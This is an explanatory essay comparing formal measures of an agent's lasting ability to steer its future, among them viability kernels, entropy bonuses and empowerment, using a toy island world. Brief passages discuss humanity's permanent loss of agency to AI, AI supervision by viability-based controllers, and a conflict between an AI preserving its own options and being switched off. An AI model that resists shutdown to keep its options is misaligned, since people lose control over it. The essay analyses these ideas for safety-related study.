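# How to define an agent's lasting ability to steer its future, as distinct from its survival

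## Why survival and the ability to steer are different things

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on information, such as a person, a group as large as humanity, or an AI system. It's easy to confuse whether an agent will survive with whether it will be able to steer, which means using its own choices to change the future in the direction it intends. Survival, or persistence, is fairly simple to define, since an agent persists as long as it never enters a state that counts as its end. Steering is harder to define, and researchers in control theory, artificial intelligence and philosophy have proposed several rival ways to measure it.

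A prisoner serving a life sentence in solitary confinement, with no prospect of release, may well live to ninety. Guards bring his meals, a doctor treats his illnesses, and the walls keep out most of what kills people elsewhere. He still has some influence on events, since he can choose whether to pace or sit, but almost nothing about next year depends on what he decides today. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists a lifetime prison sentence alongside death and permanent severe brain injury as examples of "terminal" outcomes, which either destroy their victims or irreversibly cripple their chances of living the sort of life they aspire to.

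The prisoner still has the skills he had before, such as carpentry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability because she is in no position to serve now. The ability to steer is specific in this sense. It depends on the agent's situation as well as the agent, so an agent can lose it without changing.

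Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, complains that empirical discussions of agency often conflate maintaining one's existence, which he calls "agenthood", with making a difference to the outside world, which he calls "agency". He measures agenthood using the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can keep a system within given limits forever. He measures agency by comparing what happens outside the agent under each action available to it. His demonstrations use a tiny simulated world, and he disclaims any conclusion about goals, consciousness or real organisms. The paper therefore shows that the two can be computed separately, but not how often a system has one without the other in practice. Agency in this sense is also weaker than steering, since Tsiokos deliberately leaves out intentions.

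Power and survival tend to go together. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) starts from Spinoza's *conatus*, a being's drive to persist, and argues that an agent with more influence over its future can be expected to have more ways to avoid death. This is very plausible for an animal in the wild, but it is a claim about what happens on average. A prisoner has little influence over his future and still survives, because other people keep him alive.

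### Existential catastrophe without extinction

The same distinction applies to humanity as a whole. Bostrom's 2002 paper defines an existential risk as one whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". That potential can be curtailed without any deaths. In one of his categories, the "crunch", human life continues in some form but humanity has permanently lost the chance to develop into something far more capable.

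Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later sorted existential risks into four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
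- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and then loses them for good.

Humanity can lose its potential without going extinct. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of potential as lock-in to a bad set of futures, which might be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives but cannot escape.

Under these definitions, whether an agent persists also depends on what counts as its end. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so a species that gradually re-engineered itself into something else would still have persisted, even though a strictly biological definition would count it as extinct. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes a similar caveat from Ord, who does not intend his definition to exclude the value of successors to *Homo sapiens*.

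Losing potential is still not quite the same as losing the ability to steer, because potential concerns which good futures remain open, while steering concerns whether humanity's own choices decide among them. If a benevolent machine made every important decision forever and ran the world very well, much of the value would be there, but humans would no longer be steering. Conversely, humanity could be fully able to steer until it used that ability to choose badly. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for, and points out that humanity might choose one that is dismally flawed.

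Bostrom connects survival and the ability to steer by appealing to ignorance. If people do not yet know which futures are best, there is great option value in preserving "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". He says this would take better knowledge and judgement, better global coordination, more technology and resources, and values that do not get corrupted along the way. Coordination and resources enlarge the set of options, but an agent also needs knowledge to foresee where an option leads and sound values to make it likely to want the better ones.

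Whether potential is the right notion is still disputed. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys candidate definitions and asks, among other things, whether the definition should refer to lost potential or lost expected value. For example, a humanity that could still choose well but almost certainly will not has kept its potential but lost most of its expected value.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go further than the older definitions by making the loss of control an endpoint in its own right. They distinguish three:

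- Biological: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Civilisational: the capacity to preserve or restore a viable human civilisation is permanently gone, although people may still be alive.
- Agency: humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, along with every realistic means of getting it back.

The endpoints can overlap and can come in any order. People could be numerous and prosperous and still have reached the agency endpoint, perhaps by slowly delegating to machines (gradual disempowerment) without any disaster. For Sienicki and Sienicki, meaningful agency is the practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, which does not require supervising everything.

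They then separate two quantities that most discussions of disempowerment would do well to keep apart. One is H_agency(t), the level of effective human influence at time t, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The other is a conditional probability,

Q_agency = P(humanity avoids permanent loss of agency | F),

where F is the hazardous process under assessment, and losing agency for a while and then recovering it counts as avoidance. The two can point in opposite directions. A prisoner with a release date next spring has, by analogy, a low H and a high Q. A society that has unwittingly given up its last means of revising how its automated institutions work may have a high H this year and a Q close to 0.

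Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither number is enough to show that an irreversible loss has happened. That requires a separate account of why restoration is out of reach. They also say that H has no calibrated scale. Their paper supplies a good vocabulary but no rule for computing either quantity from a description of the world, and such a rule needs more exact terms.

### States, policies and horizons

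A state is a model's complete description of the situation at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and a transition is the move to the next state after the action. Transitions may involve chance. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses the standard notation p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take given what the agent has observed. Murphy (2024) describes the general case in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of how programs learn to make sequences of decisions. The agent updates an internal record after each observation, and the policy uses that record to choose an action. If each observation reveals the whole state of the world, the policy can choose an action directly from that state.

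A measure's horizon is the number of steps ahead that it covers. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* notes that an agent seeking short-term influence will generally act differently from one seeking long-term influence.

An executable policy is one the agent can find and carry out with the information and means it has. Suppose the prisoner's door has a combination lock with a keypad on the inside. Some sequence of digits opens it, so a policy that frees him exists mathematically. But if he has no way of learning the digits, that policy is not executable for him.

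Logicians have worked on each part of this problem. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) uses a two-player game to show why finding a policy can be hard. Player A secretly picks 0 or 1, player B then picks 0 or 1, and B wins if the numbers differ. B knows that she has a winning move but not which one it is, so she can win only by luck.

Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2020), in *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols*, observe that a strategy is formally a function from states to actions, but real processes can have millions or billions of states, and people are bad at handling functions that large. They instead write strategies as lists of if-then rules and score each list by the total length of its conditions, as a stand-in for the mental effort of inventing, memorising and executing it. One can then ask whether a customer can get a ticket with a strategy of complexity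 at most 10, which is more realistic than asking whether any function would work. Their main case is a voting system from the 2014 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where a voter could check her vote afterwards by comparing her receipt with a public record, symbol by symbol. She formally had the ability to check, but people who find this tiresome will skip it if they can.

Whether an agent has enough resources for an action is the simplest part to model. Tsiokos specifies the resources each action requires and counts the action as available only if the agent has them.

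### Whose ability to steer?

Suppose a safety standard for an AI system contains the sentence "the system must keep its ability to steer". That sentence can be read in three ways, each with different requirements.

The agent may be the AI itself. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* comes close to this reading. It holds that an empowered agent should avoid death and also any course of action likely to reduce its later options. A robot that drained its battery in a ditch would break this rule.

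The agent may instead be the humans whom the AI affects. The AI can then lose all its power, as long as the humans keep theirs. A rule that protects the humans' ability to steer may require switching the AI off, which would break a rule that protects the AI's own ability to steer. The permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki worry about is that of humans.

The sentence can also refer to the humans and the AI together, as one agent that acts through both. That reading alone gives people little protection, because the pair might steer very well while the AI makes every choice.

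### A world of ten states

A small invented world lets us compare measures of steering on equal terms. The agent can stand for a person, humanity or an AI system. It has three actions in every state. It can carry out every policy considered here, because it always knows which state it is in, it knows the table below, and its actions use up no resources. Only death counts as the agent's end.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
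|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Hub | Garden | Cell |
| Garden | Garden | Hub | Raft |
| Ledge | Ledge | Cell | Death |
| Cell | Cell | Cell | Cell |
| Lottery A | A or B, by fair coin | A or B, by fair coin | A or B, by fair coin |
| Lottery B | A or B, by fair coin | A or B, by fair coin | A or B, by fair coin |
| Raft | Left wreck | Right wreck | Death |
| Left wreck | Death | Death | Death |
| Right wreck | Death | Death | Death |
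| Death | Death | Death | Death |

In this example, an agent lives on an island. The hub is a hut with a path to a garden and a trapdoor into a cell that the agent can never leave. A raft lies at the bottom of the garden. Once the agent pushes off, the current carries it towards two reefs, and it can only choose the left reef, choose the right reef or jump overboard. Hitting either reef wrecks the raft, which sinks one step later. The island also has a cliff ledge, where the agent can climb down into the cell or fall to its death, and a pair of rooms called the lottery, where a coin toss determines the agent's next room whatever it does. No path leads to the ledge or the lottery, so an agent is there only if it starts there.

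Most people will agree about most of these states, and a measure of lasting steering that contradicts them owes an explanation.

The agent can steer in the hub and the garden, and it can keep that ability indefinitely by moving back and forth between them or staying put. In each place, one action makes the agent lose this ability.

The cell is safe but powerless. It is the life prisoner's situation with even the bread and soup taken out.

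In the lottery, the agent never dies and its surroundings keep changing, but nothing it does affects where it will be next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a relevant distinction by Alfred Mele: someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in a simple sense, but lacked the control that an intentional ability requires. Tsiokos included a similar case in his tests, where an outside schedule drives the changes. An analyst who mistakes the schedule for the agent's own action will calculate that the agent has control, when under the correct model it has none.

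Over a horizon of one step, the agent's three actions on the raft lead to three different states, as many as in the hub, but over two steps they all lead to death. In the wrecks, the agent still exists for one more step but no longer has a choice.

The ledge is a harder case because the agent loses its options by using them. It can keep three actions available forever by sitting still, but the first time it does anything else, it ends up somewhere with no further choices. It does seem to have something the prisoner in the cell lacks, because it can still choose which fate it meets and when. But it cannot pursue one goal and then another, as an agent in the hub can. Reasonable people may disagree about whether to call that steering, but it would be odd for a measure to rate the ledge as highly as the hub.

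## Viability kernels: the mathematics of staying within limits

Viability theory, developed by Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators, is the branch of control theory that deals with keeping a changing system within limits. It is the standard formal account of persistence. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) lists applications to fisheries, forests, economics and social networks. The theory doesn't restrict what the agent is, so its definitions apply equally to a person, humanity or an AI system.

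The analyst first chooses a constraint set, K, of permitted states. If survival is the only concern, K contains every state except those that count as the agent's end. In the ten-state island world, K is then every state except death.

In symbols, the viability kernel of K is

Viab(K) = {x in K : some policy, started from x, surely keeps the agent in K at every later step}.

A state can be in K without being in the kernel. An agent on the raft is alive, but whatever it does, it will die within two steps. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes the general case, in which a system can avoid immediate failure but is still certain to fail within a finite time.

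For each state, a regulation map lists the actions that keep the agent in the kernel. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) defines it as a map of the available controls restricted to the viable ones. In the garden, the map includes staying put and walking to the hub, but not boarding the raft. An agent with the map doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can pick any listed action at each step and never leave K.

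The capture basin of a target set chosen by the analyst is the set of states from which the agent can reach the target in finite time. *The method of characteristics revisited* explains that the kernel is for an agent that is inside the limits and wants to stay, while the capture basin is for one that is outside and wants to get back. The hub's capture basin contains only the hub and the garden. Sienicki and Sienicki wanted a separate explanation of why restoration is out of reach before anyone declares a loss irreversible, and capture basins provide a form for that explanation. An agent outside the hub's capture basin, such as one in the cell, has lost the hub for good.

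*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) equates the viability kernel with what control engineers call the "maximal controlled invariant set" and with the "winning region" of a safety game, which a player wins by never entering a forbidden state.

### Finding the kernel by deletion

When there are finitely many states, a simple procedure finds the kernel. Start with K₀ = K and repeat

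Kₙ₊₁ = {x in Kₙ : at least one action at x leads only to states in Kₙ}

until nothing changes. In other words, write down all the permitted states, cross out any state with no action that surely leads to a state still on the list, and keep going.

On the island, the list starts with nine states. The first round removes both wrecks, because every action there leads to death. The raft stays on the list because the wrecks were still on it when the round began. The second round removes the raft, because its three actions lead to the two wrecks and death. The third round removes nothing, so the remaining six states are the kernel. The hub, garden, ledge and cell each have an action that keeps the agent where it is, and the two lottery rooms lead only to each other or themselves.

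Every state on the final list has an action that is guaranteed to lead to a state on the list, so the agent can stay among them forever. The list is also the largest set with this property. Take any set of permitted states in which the agent could stay forever. Each of its states has an action that is guaranteed to lead back into the set, so the first round deletes none of them, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. The final list therefore contains every such set, and *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) accordingly describes the kernel as the union of them all. The procedure always ends, because a finite list can shrink only finitely many times. Tsiokos computes the kernel in his simulated world this way.

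An analyst can therefore show that a state is in the kernel by finding one set of this kind that contains it. The hub and the garden form such a set, so an analyst can show that both are in the kernel without checking the other eight states. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) recommends using these sets to approximate the kernel from below, since computing the whole kernel is not easy in general.

After n rounds, the list contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay in K for at least n more steps. These intermediate lists are useful for modeling people, because nobody lives forever. If K is the set of states in which a person is alive, the person's viability kernel is empty, but the list for the next thirty years can still contain states.

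An AI system or a civilisation has a similar problem if it faces any risk it can't remove. Suppose each step carries at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, whatever the agent does. The agent then has at most a 37% chance of lasting a thousand steps and no chance of lasting forever, so its kernel is empty. An infinite-horizon kernel therefore can't distinguish an agent with excellent prospects from one that is about to die, unless the model treats small enough risks as zero.

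Most real systems also vary continuously, so analysts must lay a grid over the possible states. Kittel and colleagues describe the usual method, due to Patrick Saint-Pierre, which adds a margin of error around each predicted next state and then deletes grid points as above. The result generally includes some states that don't belong in the kernel, and the amount of computation grows rapidly with the number of variables. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) warn in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that grid methods may class unsafe states as safe. They offer a method with guaranteed bounds but test it on systems with at most five dimensions. Nobody will compute the kernel of a whole society this way, but the concept may still help us think about one.

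### What the kernel leaves out

The cell and both lottery rooms are in the kernel. If K means survival, they belong there, since an agent in any of them will never die. The agent in the cell is more secure than the agent in the hub, who could wander to the raft by mistake. But membership in the kernel doesn't distinguish an agent with a lasting choice about where it goes from an agent with no choice.

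The kernel also depends only on whether a suitable policy exists, not on whether the agent can carry it out. On the island the agent can carry out every policy, so this problem doesn't arise, but it would for most people and most AI systems.

Several researchers have refined the theory in ways that take more account of what the agent does.

### Staying within limits with and without effort

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, classify states by how much effort it takes to remain in good ones. Their agent is humanity, which they picture as the crew of a boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark stretches. The sunny stretches are desirable states. The current is what happens by default, and rowing is deliberate management, such as climate policy. They distinguish four kinds of place where the boat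 can stay in the sun forever:

- Shelters: the boat stays in the sun without any rowing.
- Glades: the boat would eventually drift into the dark, but the crew can row to a shelter without leaving the sun.
- Lakes: the crew can keep the boat in the sun by rowing again and again, or can reach a shelter by first going through the dark.
- Backwaters: the crew can keep the boat in the sun by rowing again and again, but can never reach a shelter.

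Beyond these lie worse regions, the worst being the "trenches", dark places from which the boat can never get back into the sun.

Kittel and colleagues later restated the scheme using viability theory, with a slightly simpler notion of what the crew can reach. The shelters are the viability kernel of the sunny states when only the default action is available. The shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters together are the kernel when every action is available. Capture basins of the shelters separate the glades and lakes from the backwaters.

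They tried this on a deliberately simple model of the world economy with three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. A state was desirable if excess carbon stayed below 345 gigatonnes and output stayed above its level in 2000, which they put at $40 trillion a year. Once renewable energy is cheap enough, the economy moves away from fossil fuels without further policy, so the world is in a shelter. The model also has a backwater, where even the strongest carbon taxes and subsidies it allows can't make renewables competitive. Humanity can stay within both limits there, but only by repeatedly holding down economic growth.

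A shelter and a backwater differ in how far good outcomes depend on continued control. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world" in which humanity has irreversibly changed ecosystems and controls nature down to the smallest detail. People there have a great deal of power, but outcomes stay good only if they never stop using it.

Suppose the default on the island is action 1. Every state in the kernel, including the cell, is then a shelter. The cell gets the best classification because no effort is necessary there, even though effort would achieve nothing.

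Heitzig and colleagues have a finer classification that separates the two. They call a region a "port" if the system can move freely between any two states in it. The hub and garden form one port, and the cell is another, which the agent can enter but never leave. They also describe a "port dilemma", in which a more desirable place offers less flexibility. They note that flexibility may matter when people are unsure what they will want later or what means they will have. But they weigh flexibility against desirability and don't use it to decide which states are shelters.

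### Keeping many safe actions available

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, look at how many safe actions an agent keeps. Their agents are programs trained by reinforcement learning, which means that they learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The training adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. The agent maximises

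expected total reward + α × expected total entropy,

where both totals count later steps for less, and α, called the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus.

If the agent must avoid every action that leads out of the viability kernel, its entropy in a given state can't exceed ln(m), where m is the number of viable actions there. States near danger usually have fewer viable actions, so they offer a smaller entropy bonus, and this pushes the agent away from them. In a grid world where the agent has to walk past a cliff, a higher temperature produces a longer route, farther from the edge.

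They then trained agents to control a simulated pendulum and hopping robot. They trained 25 agents at each temperature without disturbance, then tested each in 100 episodes with random noise added to its actions. With noise of up to half the strongest control input, pendulum agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, and those trained at 0.5 avoided it in essentially all of them. For the hopping robot, the success rate at the same relative noise was 31% at a temperature of 0.1 and 95% at 0.9, although results varied a lot between training runs.

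This is good evidence that keeping many viable actions helps an agent survive its own slips, at least in these two tasks. Massiani and colleagues prove that large enough penalties for failure can approximate a strict ban on unsafe actions as closely as one likes, but they support the link between entropy and robustness only with experiments. They also report that at high temperatures some of the hopping robots learned to stand still, which was safe but not what they were meant to do.

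On the island, having more viable actions doesn't seem to give an agent more ability to steer. The hub has three viable actions and the garden has two, since boarding the raft is fatal. But the cell also has three, because none of its actions leads to death. Suppose an agent in the hub cares only about entropy and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.95, as in the cliff experiment. Under its best policy, it jumps through the trapdoor with a probability of 48%, stays in the hub with 34% and visits the garden with 18%. The trapdoor is the most likely choice because the cell offers three safe actions forever.

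In the cliff world, too, once the agent reaches a target square, all four of its actions leave it there, and it keeps receiving the full entropy bonus. This is harmless if the aim is robust safety, since no slip can hurt the agent there. But the bonus depends on how many actions the agent has, even when they all do the same thing.

### Agency as influence over one's own survival

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, a comparison of natural and artificial minds, use viability to define agency itself. They start with a function V that measures how far a system is from losing its organisation, for instance by running out of energy. They then define

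J(π) = the expected total of V over a period T, if the system follows policy π,

and

agency = |∂J/∂π|,

which is how sensitive J is to changes in the policy. Roughly, a system has more agency the more its own choices affect its continued existence.

This does better than the kernel on the cell and the lottery. Nothing an agent does in either case affects its survival, so its agency is zero.

Other results are harder to accept. A crude version of the measure gives a policy one point for each of the next ten steps that the agent is alive, then subtracts the worst policy's score from the best policy's. In the hub, the best policy scores 10. The worst goes through the garden to the raft, jumps overboard and scores 2, so the difference is 8. In the garden the difference is 9. The ledge has the largest difference on the island, 10, simply because the agent can die there at once.

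Now suppose someone fences off the beach, so that the agent can no longer board the raft and action 3 in the garden leaves it where it is. An agent in the hub can still live in the hut, go to the garden or drop into the cell. But it can no longer die, so its score falls from 8 to 0, the same as in the cell. Any agent whose survival is guaranteed will also score 0, because the sensitivity is zero when every policy gives the same J, whatever else the agent can change.

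Under this definition, a king whose guards and doctors would keep him in perfect health whatever he decreed would have no agency, even if his decrees started wars. A patient who could do nothing except press a button, and had to press it every hour to keep his ventilator running, would have a lot of agency.

Solé and colleagues could answer that V is a matter of degree, and that even a well-protected king's decisions have some effect on his health. But then a war would count towards his agency only through its effect on his health, which seems like the wrong reason to count it. A better defence is that the definition suits the organisms they are interested in. Much of what a bacterium does affects whether it survives, so for a bacterium the two kinds of influence may largely coincide.

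Agency and influence over others can diverge more easily in AI systems. Solé and colleagues rate artificial systems low in agency partly because people can copy, pause or reset them without any intrinsic loss. By that standard, an AI system with a secure backup could run a country's power grid and still have very little agency. A low agency score therefore doesn't mean that the system has little influence over anyone else's future.

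### Writing more into the limits

A defender of viability theory can reply that K doesn't have to mean survival. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) apply the theory to supervising running AI agents, with limits on the agents' behaviour. Their system estimates risks that no single action reveals, such as gradual drift in behaviour, and its automatic controller can respond by tightening an agent's restrictions or stopping it. They prove that the kernel under these rules is never empty, because stopping is always allowed. This is a fairly weak guarantee, since a stopped agent will obey any limit on its behaviour. They also hypothesise that the controller can keep an agent within limits without stopping it, which would be a stronger result, but they leave empirical tests for later work.

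Heitzig and colleagues define limits just as flexibly, suggesting that the sunny region might contain the states that satisfy a human rights charter or the United Nations' development goals. Similarly, K might be restricted to states in which the agent can steer its future.

On the island, this means removing the cell and the lottery rooms, along with death, from the permitted states and rerunning the deletion procedure. This deletes the wrecks and the raft as before, leaving the hub, the garden and the ledge. The new regulation map excludes the trapdoor, which the survival kernel allowed.

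But the analyst already knew that an agent in the cell is powerless and wrote that into K. The procedure only removed the other states that had to go as a result. An agent on the ledge can stay within the new limits only if it never moves, and someone still has to decide whether such an agent can steer.

Limits on welfare don't guarantee that people can steer their own future, because a machine that made every decision for humanity could meet every development goal and stay within those limits forever. The limits have to include the ability to steer, which requires a test for whether an agent in a given state has it. Counting viable actions fails as a test because the agent has as many in the cell as in the hub. In the cell, though, the agent's choice of action has no effect on what happens next. Empowerment measures the strength of that effect.

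## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can change what happens

Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what it will later observe. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) while looking for one quantity that any animal or robot could use to judge its situation. They began with things that are good for particular agents, such as sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and argued that all of these give the agent more options. Players of the board game Othello similarly prefer, as a rule of thumb, positions that leave them more moves, other things being equal.

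Counting moves fails in the cell, as before, and one move can have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines. They treat the agent's actions as the signal sent and its later sensor reading as the signal received. The agent's choice made a difference if the reading gives an onlooker any clue to what the agent did, and otherwise it made none.

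Empowerment was developed with organisms and robots in mind, but its definition requires only actions and observations, so the agent can also be a person, humanity or an AI system.

### From entropy to channel capacity

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the field, build up the definition in steps. The starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone observes it:

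H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum covers every possible value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, three equally likely outcomes have 1.58 bits, and a certain outcome has 0.

Let A be the agent's action and S the state it observes afterwards. H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, once one knows the action. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing the action reduces the uncertainty:

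I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Suppose an agent in the hub chooses among its three actions with equal probability. An onlooker who doesn't see the choice has 1.58 bits of uncertainty about where the agent will be next, and one who does see it has none. The mutual information between the action and the next location is therefore 1.58 bits. In the cell it is 0, because the onlooker has no uncertainty even without seeing the choice.

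Mutual information depends on the agent's habits. An agent in the hub who always stays put would score 0, even though it could leave whenever it liked. To measure what the agent could do, Klyubin and colleagues take the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions would produce, which engineers call the channel capacity. Over n steps, from a present state s, the formula is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

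where A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions, Sₙ is what the agent observes after the last of them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The agent doesn't have to behave in the way that achieves the maximum. Empowerment describes its potential influence, whatever it ends up doing.

The formula becomes much simpler when chance plays no part. Each sequence of actions then has exactly one outcome, so H(S | A) is 0, and H(S) is largest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely. Salge and colleagues conclude that empowerment in such a world is

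Eₙ(s) = log₂(number of distinguishable states the agent can be in after n steps).

An agent with 3 bits of empowerment can therefore choose among eight outcomes.

### Why the agent's choices aren't all equally likely

Assuming that the agent picks every action with equal probability avoids the search for a maximum, but it can severely underestimate the agent's influence. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If all 100 are equally likely, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), even though the agent can choose either state at will. The mutual information is highest when the agent takes the hundredth action with probability one half. That maximum, about 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit, is the agent's empowerment.

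The same problem gets worse over longer horizons. Jung and colleagues work through a world of three states, one of which the agent can never leave. In another, the agent's two actions lead to different outcomes. Jung and colleagues convert the results from that second state into an effective number of options. If all action sequences are equally likely, the number falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because most of the 32 possible five-step sequences end in the state the agent can't leave. If the probabilities are chosen to maximize the number, it stays at 2 throughout.

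When actions have uncertain outcomes, counting states isn't enough, and researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action the same probability. For a horizon of several steps, treat each sequence as one action.
2. For each action a, compute d(a) = Σ p(s | a) ln[p(s | a) / p(s)], where the sum covers the outcomes s, and p(s) is the overall probability of s under the current mix of actions. This is large when a tends to produce outcomes that the mix as a whole rarely produces.
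3. Multiply the probability of each action by e^d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of d(a), weighted by the current probabilities, stops changing. That average is the empowerment, in nats.

In the example with 100 actions, the common outcome starts with a probability of 0.99 and the rare one with 0.01, so e^d(a) is 1/0.99 for each of the 99 similar actions and 100 for the last one. The 99 actions then have a combined weight of 0.99 × 1/0.99 = 1, and the last has a weight of 0.01 × 100 = 1. Rescaling makes both weights one half, which is already the right answer. One round is always enough in a world without chance, because the procedure divides each action's probability by that of its outcome. Noisy worlds generally take more rounds.

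The number of possible action sequences makes empowerment hard to compute in practice. An agent with three actions has 59,049 sequences of ten steps. Jung and colleagues report that the computation needed for each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, which is about 3.5 billion in this example.

### Empowerment on the island

Chance affects only the lottery on the island, so for the other states we only need to count the states the agent can be in after each number of steps. The values below are in bits.

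| State | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.81 |
| Garden | 1.58 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Ledge | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Raft | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrecks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In two steps, an agent in the hub can end up in the hub, the garden, the cell or on the raft, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An agent in the garden can end up in any of those four places, in either of the two wrecks, or dead, so its empowerment is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits.

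The viability kernel put the hub, the cell and the lottery in the same class. Empowerment separates the hub from the other two, as a measure of steering should, but it doesn't separate the cell from death. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv observe in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, that an agent's empowerment drops to zero when it dies, because all its actions then have the same effect. Salge and colleagues go further and call zero empowerment equivalent to the agent's death, although a prisoner with no empowerment is still alive. A measure of steering can reasonably give a powerless agent and a dead one the same score, but an analyst who also cares about survival has to measure survival separately.

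The raft shows the danger of a short horizon. With a one-step horizon, the raft scores as highly as the hub. An agent that always moved to the state with the highest one-step empowerment would have no reason to avoid the raft, because staying in the garden, walking to the hut and pushing off all lead to states with 1.58 bits of empowerment. With a two-step horizon, the agent would never board. But a longer horizon would fail in the same way on a longer voyage. If the raft could wander among different channels for twenty steps before reaching the reefs, a ten-step measure could give it a high score until the tenth step.

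The garden has the highest two-step score partly because empowerment counts ways to die as options. In four of its seven outcomes, the agent is dead or soon will be. Suppose someone again fences off the beach. The agent loses only its access to the raft and the deaths that follow, yet empowerment over three or more steps falls from 2.81 bits to 1.58 at both the hub and the garden. The survival-based measure of agency from Solé and colleagues did worse in this case, falling to 0, but a drop of nearly half still overstates how much control the fence takes away.

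After the fence goes up, the hub and the ledge have the same empowerment at every horizon, because the agent can reach three destinations from either one. Empowerment doesn't depend on whether the agent can go anywhere afterwards. On the ledge, empowerment drops from 1.58 bits to zero the first time the agent moves. A high score over a long horizon therefore shows only that many end points are available now, and isn't evidence that the ability to steer will last.

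### Variety without control

In the lottery, an agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about its next room. Learning which action it took leaves that uncertainty at 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. Subtracting H(S | A) in the formula removes variety that the agent doesn't cause.

Some related proposals reward variety itself. Wissner-Gross and Freer's causal entropic forces push a system towards states from which its possible future paths have the highest entropy. Salge and colleagues describe the result as a simpler kind of proto-empowerment, though deriving it from basic physics would require a principle that nobody had yet derived. Over ten steps, the lottery has 1,024 equally likely paths, or 10 bits of path entropy, and the cell has one path, or 0 bits, but the agent has no more control in the lottery than in the cell.

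The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for varied actions and for varied states following from them. If the two kinds of variety count equally, each step in the lottery earns up to 2.58 bits, with 1.58 from the choice among three actions and 1 from the coin. A step in the hub earns at most 1.58 bits because its transitions are certain, so the lottery would score higher. Neither quantity would be a good measure of steering, but this isn't necessarily a flaw in either proposal, since an agent that seeks variety may explore well.

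*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) discusses a third quantity, predictive information, which is the mutual information between an agent's past and future observations. It is high when the future is varied but predictable, and 0 when everything is random, as in the lottery. But an agent can also predict its future without controlling it. If the two rooms alternated on a fixed timetable and the agent was equally likely to start in either, the agent could predict the next room from the current one. Predictive information would rise to 1 bit, even though the agent couldn't change which room came next.

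### What the agent can perceive

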